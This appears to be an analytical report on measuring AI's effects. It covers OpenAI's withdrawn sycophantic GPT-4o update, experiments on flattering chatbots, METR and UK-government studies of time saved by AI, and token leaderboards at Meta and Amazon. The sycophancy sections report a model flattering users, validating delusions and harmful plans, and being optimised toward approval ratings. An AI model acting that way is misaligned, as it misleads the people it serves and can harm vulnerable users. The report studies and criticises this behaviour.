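Measuring outcomes would have been difficult because people use ChatGPT for thousands of purposes, and no single result covers them all. OpenAI could still have measured outcomes for some purposes, for example by asking a sample of users a week later whether the code had run or how a difficult conversation with a colleague had gone after they got ChatGPT's advice. Answers to the second question would be self-reports, but the users would by then have seen the consequences of the advice.

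### Release, complaints and withdrawal

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT praised them lavishly and called them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions more worrying reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive plans. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

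Public complaints exposed in a weekend a problem that the A/B test had missed. One reason is that a thumbs-up rates a single answer, while a complaint can describe and name a pattern across many answers. Other people can also check a complaint. Anyone who doubted the story about the cereal cafe could ask ChatGPT a similar question.

The complaints are much weaker evidence of what most users thought, because they came from the most vocal users. Most of the others may well have still liked the update. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what people wrote about sycophancy in ChatGPT. In about 9.5% of the discussions, users raised serious concerns, such as ChatGPT validating harmful thoughts, but some users valued the validation and treated the system as a form of therapy.

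Complaints also seem to have been more useful for detecting a sudden change than a persistent fault. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which staff called GG. That version had provoked no comparable outcry, although it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. In March, Altman and other executives had received a wave of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. The senders were delighted, so a system that collected only complaints would have missed them.

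Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are the closest thing to outcome evidence in the episode, but they provide little evidence about the April update, which was live for only a few days. There was also no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

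### The same ratings as reward and as evidence

OpenAI used people's approval twice, once to train the model and once to decide whether the trained model was good enough. Suppose that a user's rating *R* depends on how useful an answer is, *U*, and how flattering it is, *F*:

*R* = *U* + *F* + noise

If nobody has trained the model on *R*, an update that raises *R* has probably raised *U*, because nothing in the training specifically encourages flattery. Training on *R*, however, pushes the model towards whatever raises the rating most easily. If flattery is easier to learn than usefulness, *F* may rise by four points while *U* rises by one. An A/B test would then correctly show that ratings are five points higher, but this mainly confirms that the training worked. The result would be the same if usefulness had risen by five points and flattery had not risen at all.

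The A/B test used new conversations, so it can reveal whether training picked up the quirks of the particular people who pressed the feedback buttons. But if the new users share a bias with the earlier ones, such as a general liking for flattery, the test will miss it. A larger test does not solve this problem, just as averaging did not remove a shared bias among the raters in Kenya.

The way OpenAI chose the final version added to the problem. Engineers had made many versions of the update, and OpenAI tested a handful of them on users. It chose the version, called HH by staff, whose answers users preferred and which brought them back most often. Choosing the highest-rated of several candidates favours the most flattering one, much as training does, but more weakly. If people return to a model for the same reason that they rate it highly, the return rate could not serve as an independent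 check either.

Thumbs ratings have other weaknesses. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, wonders who regularly presses thumbs-up in a chat window. People press thumbs-down when they are frustrated, and OpenAI agrees that it usually means something went wrong. The meaning of a thumbs-up is much less certain. Lambert also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks that sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. A stranger has less reason to enjoy praise for someone else's business plan. Users also typically rate advice before acting on it, when they cannot yet know whether it was good.

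### Experiments on flattery and its effects

The equation assumes that people reward flattery and that flattery can harm them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested both assumptions in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They first measured how often 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done. One set of 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models still sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average.

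Three preregistered experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight turns. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives the difference, in points, that the flattering replies made.

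| Experiment | Participants | Rated quality of the reply | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, style varied | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 (21% lower) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 (10% lower) |

People gave higher marks to the replies that left them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. Participants in the live chat were about 13% more inclined to use the flattering model again. Many called such models "objective" or "fair". Neither a colder tone nor knowing that an AI had written the reply detectably weakened the effect on people's willingness to apologise or change their behaviour.

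The effects were smallest in the live chat, the setting most like ordinary use, where willingness to repair was 0.22 to 0.75 points lower (95% interval). It is also harder to call that drop a harm. A crowd had judged the user to be in the wrong in the imagined quarrels, but nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some participants may have owed no apology. The measure also records what participants said they intended minutes after the conversation, not outcomes such as whether two friends made up. The letters that participants wrote to the other person come closer to behaviour. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattering ones.

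A more serious limitation is that the experiments had no neutral condition. They compared endorsement with disapproval, so disapproval may have caused part of the difference by making people more contrite than they would otherwise have been. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found that participants often took them as agreement.

No exact replication seems to have appeared yet. The closest follow-up is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper and so is not fully independent. It includes a neutral AI that gave several perspectives without taking a side. In a study of 1,099 people who discussed conflicts, the flattering AI did not increase blame of the other person or reduce perspective-taking compared with the neutral one. The study measured different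 things from the earlier paper, so this is not a failed replication, but it suggests that the disapproving replies produced some of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 participants. Those who talked to the flattering AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social life than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The evidence that people like flattery was stronger. When 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

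The most telling result for the thumbs buttons comes from *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), which tested one model under four conditions: instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, or given no such instructions. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the version without instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and the study did not show that they preferred the version without instructions to the strongly sycophantic one. The ratings thus did not distinguish a version that ended up correct more than half the time from one that rarely did. However, accuracy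 and approval were measured on different tasks, and people may have rated the objective version lower because of its tone rather than its disagreement.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had about 1,000 people read replies to work and personal conflicts at five levels of validation, from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence rose with mild validation and fell when it became excessive. However, the participants were reading about a scripted scenario, and flattery is probably easier to notice when it is aimed at somebody else. At best, then, user ratings might discourage extreme flattery while still rewarding a moderate amount.

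### Whether the testers should have overruled the data

Willison thought that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks. OpenAI came close to agreeing when it called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote that it should have paid closer attention to the testers, who had noticed a problem that its other measures had missed. The testers' opinion was the most independent evidence available, because they judged the model against a standard of behaviour rather than by whether they had enjoyed the answer.

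How much weight their opinion deserved depends partly on what they had said. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some thought that the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a sharper warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had found HH off, and they report that it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a channel on Slack, the company's internal chat service, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding. In that case OpenAI's main failure was one of communication, because nobody created a test for a fault that staff had already named.

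If OpenAI's account is complete, the case for overruling the data is much weaker. A feeling that something is off gives engineers nothing specific to fix, and it may be common. Lambert notes that AI developers often encounter models that seem odd, and that it is very hard to say what is wrong with them. He adds that the other scores looked strong, and estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release.

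It is not known how often testers' doubts about an update prove unfounded. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten has a serious fault and that testers object to 80% of the faulty ones. If they also object to 30% of the sound ones, only about 23% of their objections are justified, and a company that always acted on them would mostly hold back sound updates. If they object to just 5% of the sound ones, about 64% of their objections are justified. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before the post-mortem, but it has not said how many of them testers had doubts about. The April case became famous because the doubts proved right, and doubts about an update that then caused no trouble would have attracted no attention.

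The testers' unease justified further investigation, whether or not it justified cancelling the launch. Postponing a personality update by a week or two does little harm, and a few dozen prompts containing bad business ideas might have been enough for OpenAI to turn that vague unease into a specific finding. Such checks would probably have been worthwhile even with three false alarms for every real problem.

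### What OpenAI changed

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy or a qualitative judgement and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and list known limitations when it announces an update. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That would help with advice that disappoints people later, but satisfaction is still a human judgement. In the three-week trial, people kept finding the flattering AI more helpful than the neutral one.

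OpenAI later reported sycophancy evaluations in its *GPT-5 System Card*, which accompanied the model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 and lists less sycophancy among that model's main advances. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes the figures. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In real traffic from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI was now using A/B tests to measure sycophancy as well as users' approval, which is an improvement. But the figures measure the model's behaviour, so the effect on users still has to be inferred.

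OpenAI also gave expert judgement a more formal role. For an update in October 2025, it consulted more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) claims 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. The addendum's evaluations, including a new set on emotional reliance, use OpenAI's automated graders, which are a proxy for the experts' judgements.

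It remains unclear how much weight thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings now have in training, or whether a tester's unease about a model's personality has since stopped a launch. In April, users had complained that the chatbot flattered them too much. When GPT-5 came out four months later, some complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. By mid-October, Altman was ready to give users a warmer chatbot again, writing that the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues. An internal memo that month set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

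## Time saved by AI assistants, as reported and as measured

A self-report such as "this tool saves me half an hour a day" includes a guess about how long the work would have taken without the tool, although the number makes it look more factual than a thumbs-up. In 2025, researchers at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, compared guesses of this kind with the time programmers actually spent. The programmers thought AI had cut the time their tasks took by a fifth, but the tasks had taken almost a fifth longer with AI.

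### METR's trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

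Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers usually recorded their screens, and they noted how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, and took an average of two hours per task.

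Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look better by splitting one job into three. Time per task is therefore an outcome measure for anyone who wants the same work done sooner. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or completed tasks, and those counts can rise without more work getting done.

| Estimate | Change in time per task with AI allowed |
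|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting the result | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecasting the result | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more (95% interval 2% to 39% more) |

A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 80 minutes with it based on the developers' estimate, but 119 minutes based on the measured effect.

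The raw averages give an even larger slowdown, 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

log *T* = α + β·*AI* + δ·log *F* + error

where *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 for tasks with AI allowed and 0 for the others, and *F* is the developer's forecast for the task without AI. The coefficient β compares tasks that the developers expected to be equally long, and it corresponds to the 19%.

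The slowdown is only just distinguishable from no effect, and one of the other methods that Becker and colleagues tried gave a somewhat wider interval. The evidence for a gap between belief and measurement is stronger. Even at the favourable end of the interval, AI lengthened the tasks by 2%, whereas the developers believed it had shortened them by 20%.

The developers reported these times themselves, but their reports closely matched screen recordings on a subset of tasks where Becker and colleagues could compare the two. The slowdown on those tasks was 24% based on the developers' reports and 25% based on the length of the recordings. The developers misjudged the effect of AI on their time, even though they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without.

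Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, so AI had less to add, and the projects were large and complex. The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the code, and its output was unreliable enough that developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The developers were also too optimistic about AI and may have kept using it where it did not help. The evidence for each reason is only suggestive, because the trial was small and its subgroups were tiny. For example, the only developer who seemed to have more than 50 hours of practice with Cursor was roughly 25% faster with AI. A second developer, who had been slower with AI, later told the researchers that their experience had been misreported and was actually over 100 hours. Including that developer brings AI's estimated effect on the speed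 of practised users to roughly zero.

The trial does not show that AI slowed programmers in general, even in early 2025. The same tools might well have sped up someone starting a small new project or working on unfamiliar code.

### The follow-up in 2026

The slowdown measured in 2025 does not describe current tools. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and many programmers have since moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a programming task with much less supervision.

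METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, this time paying developers $50 an hour. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial. For these ten, tasks now took an estimated 18% less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change, and METR regards both estimates as unreliable.

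The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it, though the lower pay probably deterred some too. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

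Withholding such tasks can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to eight of them but cuts the other two to an hour each. Over all ten tasks, AI reduces the total from 100 hours to 82, a saving of 18%. If the developer withholds one of the two tasks where AI helps, the measured saving falls to 10%, and if the developer withholds both, it falls to zero.

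METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the benefit. This depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI helps with most. In the first trial, they badly misjudged its overall effect, but they may be better at comparing tasks. In 2025, they said that AI helped more with unfamiliar work, and the measured slowdown was smaller on such work. This evidence is only moderate, but it makes METR's conclusion plausible.

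Agents also made time harder to record. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and then did not know how many minutes to assign to each task. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none.

METR thinks developers were probably getting a larger speed-up in early 2026 than a year earlier, and bases this largely on conversations with them. It gives their judgements more weight than its own measurement, which reverses the usual ranking. That is reasonable for the direction of the change, because the measured figure is too low for a known reason. The conversations are much less useful for the size of the change, because some developers claim very large speed-ups, and METR warns that such claims can be quite unreliable.

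The 2025 finding that still matters is the gap between how much time people believed they saved and how much they were measured to save. The gap may be smaller, or even reversed, for other people or newer tools. But experienced professionals were still wrong about whether a tool saved them time after many hours of using it, so a survey of less experienced users needs some independent check.

### Microsoft Copilot in the UK government

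British civil servants have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook, Teams and Excel. The best-known result comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which covered 20,000 staff in 12 organisations between September and December 2024. Users estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day.

The 26-minute figure comes from a survey with 7,115 responses. People chose a range for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the analysts used the midpoint of each range, counting the top one as 60 minutes. Capping the top range was cautious, but using midpoints can't correct for people misjudging how much time they saved. The survey had no comparison group. Respondents may also have been more enthusiastic about Copilot than other licence holders, since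 only 2% of them had never used it, whereas around 20% of licence holders did not use it in a typical 30-day period.

A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament (2025) said the experiment had used a "robust methodology". Microsoft presented the result as nearly two weeks saved per person per year. The Government Digital Service made a similar calculation, but its report cautions readers to consult other research on what self-reported savings are worth in practice.

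The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, looked more closely at the use of its own 1,000 licences in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Staff kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They also recorded whether they had used Copilot's output and whether they would have done the task at all without a licence. If they had discarded the output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot, the analysts counted the time spent as a loss.

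Correcting for the answers to these two questions reduces the mean saving from about an hour per task to a little under half an hour, when the department's averages are weighted by how often people recorded each kind of task. The correction may go too far, since a task that someone does only because of Copilot might still be useful, such as a summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have written up. But using the uncorrected figure means assuming that every such task was worth all the hours it would have taken by hand, which is surely worse.

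The department also watched six people do short tasks with Copilot and five others do them without it. An analyst scored the results for accuracy and quality without knowing who had used Copilot. The table compares these sessions with the diaries. Times are in minutes and seconds, and accuracy is out of 5.

| Task | Hours saved in diaries, before and after correction | Observed time with and without Copilot | Observed accuracy with and without Copilot |
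|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 1.6, then 0.8 | 12:37 and 41:34 | 4 and 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2, then 0.2 | 7:30 and 7:43 | 4.3 and 4 |
| Presentations | 0.8, then 0 | 10:47 and 18:30 | 1.5 and 5 |
| Data analysis | 2.0, then 0.6 | 25:01 and 20:33 | 1.5 and 2.7 |

With so few people, any of these differences could come from one slow or unskilled participant. The presentation results in the table are still a useful warning against measuring only time, because Copilot users finished more than seven minutes sooner but produced much less accurate slides. For data analysis, the diaries recorded a time saving, but the people observed using Copilot were slower and less accurate.

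The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without a licence noticed no improvement. These findings are weak evidence against a gain, because productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it.

A later study, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), surveyed 1,716 staff with a Copilot licence and a comparison group of 2,535 without one. It estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day "across 8 routine tasks", with an interval from 17 to 22 minutes.

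The comparison group is an improvement, but the 19-minute figure is difficult to interpret. It is the average of separate estimates for the eight tasks, which range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching. Taken literally, the estimates imply that someone who does all eight tasks saves more than two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe when only 30% of users said they saved more than an hour. The figure is therefore not a more rigorous version of the 26 minutes in the cross-government survey, even though the two look similar.

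The estimate also depends heavily on the adjustment for people's interest in AI, which raised it from between 10 and 12 minutes to 19. The department suggests that people keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway, which would hide some of the saving. But licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and these people described their original interest only after months of using Copilot. If using it had changed how they remembered that interest, the adjustment could have introduced an error. All the outcomes are also self-reported, so a comparison group cannot show whether either group estimated its time correctly.

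The trials produced different results even for simple tasks. For scheduling meetings, users in the cross-government trial reported saving 9 minutes, and the Department for Work and Pensions estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. The diaries at Business and Trade showed a loss of about 36 minutes per task after correction, although this was based on only 14 entries. Differences in the questions probably explain part of the variation, but a manager who saw only one of these figures could not know that the results varied.

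### Why people misjudge the time they save

The most basic difficulty in reporting time saved is that people usually do a task only once. A civil servant who drafts a briefing with Copilot knows how long it took, but has to imagine how long it would have taken without Copilot. METR's developers reported their actual times accurately and still got the effect wrong, so much of the error probably comes from this imagined comparison.

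People may also mistake less effort for less time. One developer in METR's study said that work with AI "felt like less effort", and another had not really thought about some of the problems, though another noticed no difference in effort. An hour of reading suggestions may seem shorter than 50 minutes of concentrated programming. Becker and colleagues could not establish how much this mattered.

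Small pieces of work around the main task are easy to leave out of estimates of time saved. In the labelled recordings of tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing instructions to the AI, and were idle for a somewhat larger share of their time than in tasks without AI. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and started again by hand. A civil servant at Work and Pensions found that checking Copilot's search results took so long that it would have been better to do the work manually from the start. But in about half of the diary entries on emails at Business and Trade, people said that they had spent less time on checking with Copilot.

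Wanting to keep the tool can also influence how much time users say it saves. In the cross-government trial, 82% of users did not want to go back to working without Copilot. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 77% were extremely interested in keeping their licence, and the department acknowledges that this may have affected what they said about time. A user who is unsure whether they saved 20 minutes or 40 can honestly choose the higher range. This cannot explain every overestimate, however, because METR's developers could go on using AI whatever they answered.

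Errors in self-reported time savings vary in size, so a manager cannot correct a survey by, say, halving every answer. In METR's first trial, participants reported on average that AI had saved them time, when it had slowed them down.

### What self-reports measure well

People are usually the best source on whether they like a tool and find their work less tiring. At the Department for Business and Trade, 72% of diarists were satisfied with Copilot and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. Randomly chosen staff were about as satisfied as volunteers, so the volunteers' enthusiasm probably does not explain the result. The developers in METR's trial also seem to have valued AI for something other than speed, since 69% kept using Cursor afterwards.

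Interviews can reveal benefits that measures of time would miss. A civil servant with a hearing disability explained that meetings were exhausting because missing a moment meant losing track. With Copilot taking notes, they could relax enough to take a sip of water. That would be a good reason to provide Copilot even if it saved no time.

Asking people how satisfied they are today is safer than asking how much Copilot has changed their satisfaction, because the second question again requires them to imagine working without it. The comparison group at the Department for Work and Pensions is most useful here. After adjustment, Copilot users rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale than similar non-users did. This could still be partly because more contented or ambitious people obtained licences.

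Satisfaction is less informative about the quality of the work. Users at Business and Trade were satisfied with at least 74% of the data analyses they did with Copilot, although Copilot users did worse on data analysis in the observed sessions. Similarly, all the Kenyan clinicians believed that AI had improved their care. But dissatisfaction can indicate where to look for faults. In the diaries, users were least satisfied with presentations, and the slides in the observed sessions were poor.

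### From 26 minutes to a claimed saving

Suppose an organisation with 10,000 staff applies the cross-government trial's figure of 26 minutes saved per person per day. Its staff would save 260,000 minutes a day, or about 4,333 hours. That equals the time of 578 full-time employees working seven and a half hours a day. Over 225 working days, the organisation would save 975,000 hours.

The calculation assumes that all of the reported time is real and that all of it goes into useful work. A more careful version is

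useful saving = *N* × *m* × *r* × *u*

where *N* is the number of staff, *m* is the reported saving per person, *r* is the share of it that is real, and *u* is the share of the real saving that people put to use. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that half of the time is real and that two-fifths of the real part goes into useful work.

| Assumption | Minutes per person per day | Hours per year, all staff | Full-time equivalent |
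|---|---|---|---|
| All of the reported time counts | 26 | 975,000 | 578 |
| Half of it is real | 13 | 487,500 | 289 |
| Two-fifths of the real part is put to use | 5.2 | 195,000 | 116 |

Together, these two assumptions remove four-fifths of the claimed saving, though neither is extreme. If *r* is negative, as it was for METR's developers in 2025, there is no saved time to use.

Little is known about *u*. At Work and Pensions, 89% of the users who saved time said they spent it on other work, but nobody measured what that work achieved. Staff at Business and Trade mentioned strategic work, training and lunchtime walks, which may benefit staff but do not increase the department's output. Savings of a few minutes at a time are also difficult to combine into longer periods, and 10,000 people each finishing slightly earlier does not allow a manager to remove 116 posts.

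How much the errors matter depends on the decision. If a licence costs £250 a year and an hour of work is worth £25, the licence pays for itself when it produces ten useful hours a year, or about 2.7 minutes per working day. The reduced estimate of 5.2 minutes is almost twice that. Buying licences could therefore be sensible even if most of the reported saving is not real, but a plan to cut 578 posts would fail under the same assumptions.

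An organisation that wants to know *r* and *u* for its own staff could allocate licences by lottery when it has fewer licences than applicants. It could compare how quickly staff with and without licences complete the same kinds of casework, and how often somebody has to correct the result. METR's second experiment suggests doing this early, before staff become unwilling to work without AI.

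## Token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

In early 2026, several technology companies tracked or ranked their staff by the number of tokens they used. Token counts show only how much text an AI system has processed for someone, whereas a survey about minutes saved is at least about a benefit. Some employees responded by giving AI agents pointless work. By the summer, the best-known leaderboards at Meta and Amazon had closed, and many companies were limiting the AI use they had recently encouraged.

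### How the leaderboards began and ended

Agents made very high token counts possible. *Tech workers go all-in on AI, but returns may be flattening* (2026), a New York Times column that The Indian Express republished, gives a figure of about 10,000 tokens for a student's essay with several revisions. A start-up founder told the columnist that a single agent running all week uses 700 million. Some executives treated high consumption as a good sign. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia and so profits from heavy use, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens.

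A Meta employee built a token-use leaderboard named Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The leaderboard disappeared in April, two days after the technology news site The Information wrote about it.

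In May, *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* (Financial Times, 2026) described similar behaviour at Amazon. Employees said that colleagues were using MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating agents, to automate unnecessary tasks and increase their token counts. Amazon closed one leaderboard, KiroRank, on 29 May.

Much of what outsiders know about these leaderboards comes from unnamed employees and leaked memos. The table separates these sources from the companies' own statements.

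| Question | What the company stated | What employees said, mostly anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Who closed Meta's leaderboard? | The employee who built it, without a request from Meta | A notice on the leaderboard blamed the sharing of its data outside Meta |
| Was KiroRank official? | No, it was a test version that only some employees used | It was widely accessible |
| Why did KiroRank close? | It had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use | Staff suspected that cheating and cost were the reasons |
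| Did Amazon require AI use? | No | Amazon had a target for more than 80% of developers to use AI each week |
| Did token counts affect careers at Amazon? | No, Amazon does not use them to measure performance | Managers looked at them, and one employee cheated after a review criticised them for using AI too little |

404 Media reported the official reason for closing KiroRank and spoke to employees who admitted cheating. Mediaweek reported the detail about the performance review. Amazon's statements are partly compatible with its employees' accounts, because a company can have a target for its developers as a whole without requiring any particular team to use AI, and a manager can look at a number that the company has told managers not to use. The scale of the padding is unknown because neither Meta nor Amazon has published figures on it.

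Leaked messages suggest that senior managers recognised the problem. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had said publicly that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive, adding, "Keep doing it. No limit." He later wrote in a memo that token use alone was "not a measure of impact of any kind", as The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing* reports.

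Another Meta memo, sent in June to about 6,000 employees, reportedly forecast that internal AI use would cost billions of dollars in 2026 and announced budgets starting in 2027. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists AT&T, Uber and Walmart among the other companies capping use. The research firm SemiAnalysis spoke to more than 50 corporate customers and found that most now had AI budgets. IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* gives examples of these budgets, from $250 to about $2,000 per employee per month.

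### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law doesn't explain why a measure becomes unreliable once it is a target, and the remedy depends on the reason. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four variants in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), all of which apply to token leaderboards to some degree.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. A developer's token count depends on how much useful work they do with AI, but also on the size of the code base, the choice of model and how carefully they write instructions. Several of these factors probably raise the count of the person at the top of a list of 85,000, so their lead in tokens exaggerates their lead in useful work, even if everyone is honest.

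*Extremal* Goodhart means that a relationship seen in the ordinary range may not hold at the extremes. Meta's top user averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, about as many as 94 agents would use running continuously at the founder's rate of 700 million a week. Developers who use ten million tokens may usually achieve more than those who use one million, but that is little evidence that someone who uses 281 billion achieves more still, since one person could hardly check the work of 94 agents.

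The *causal* variant applies when a proxy and a result rise together but raising the proxy does not raise the result. Bosworth's best engineer may use many tokens because he has many good ideas, in which case a less inventive colleague would gain little from using as many. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one software company, provides some evidence of this kind of selection. Developers who adopted AI early were already submitting more changes than their colleagues, by nearly two standard deviations, before they started using it.

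*Adversarial* Goodhart arises when people with their own goals learn what the target is. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, quotes a Microsoft engineer who was afraid of seeming to use too little AI. The engineer asked AI questions that the documentation already answered, and had it build prototypes that nobody wanted. At Salesforce, according to an engineer there, developers looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed to spend slightly more than the average. Employees can do this without wanting to harm the company if they care more about their jobs than about its token bill.

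Adversarial behaviour probably did the most to make the token count unreliable, because employees could easily inflate it, for example by leaving an agent running overnight. A statistician could adjust for the size of the code base, but would find it much harder to correct for prototypes that employees never meant to use.

### How judging people changes the count

Managers could at first learn from Microsoft's leaderboard that experienced people were trying the tools. When Orosz reported on it in January, some of the company's most senior engineers were among the top five users, although engineers at that level had generally written little code. A few months later, some similar activity came from people who were afraid of a low score.

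A made-up example shows how much less informative token counts can become when people pad them. Suppose a company has 1,000 developers, and 200 of them do a lot of useful work with AI. Before the company judges anyone by token use, 80% of these 200 have high counts, and so do 10% of the other 800. So 240 developers have high counts, and 160 of them (67%) do a lot of useful work with AI.

Now the company starts to reward high counts, and half the developers with low counts begin padding theirs. The high group grows to 620, of whom 180, or 29%, are doing a lot of useful work with AI. Choosing developers at random would give 20%, so choosing those with high counts is now only slightly better.

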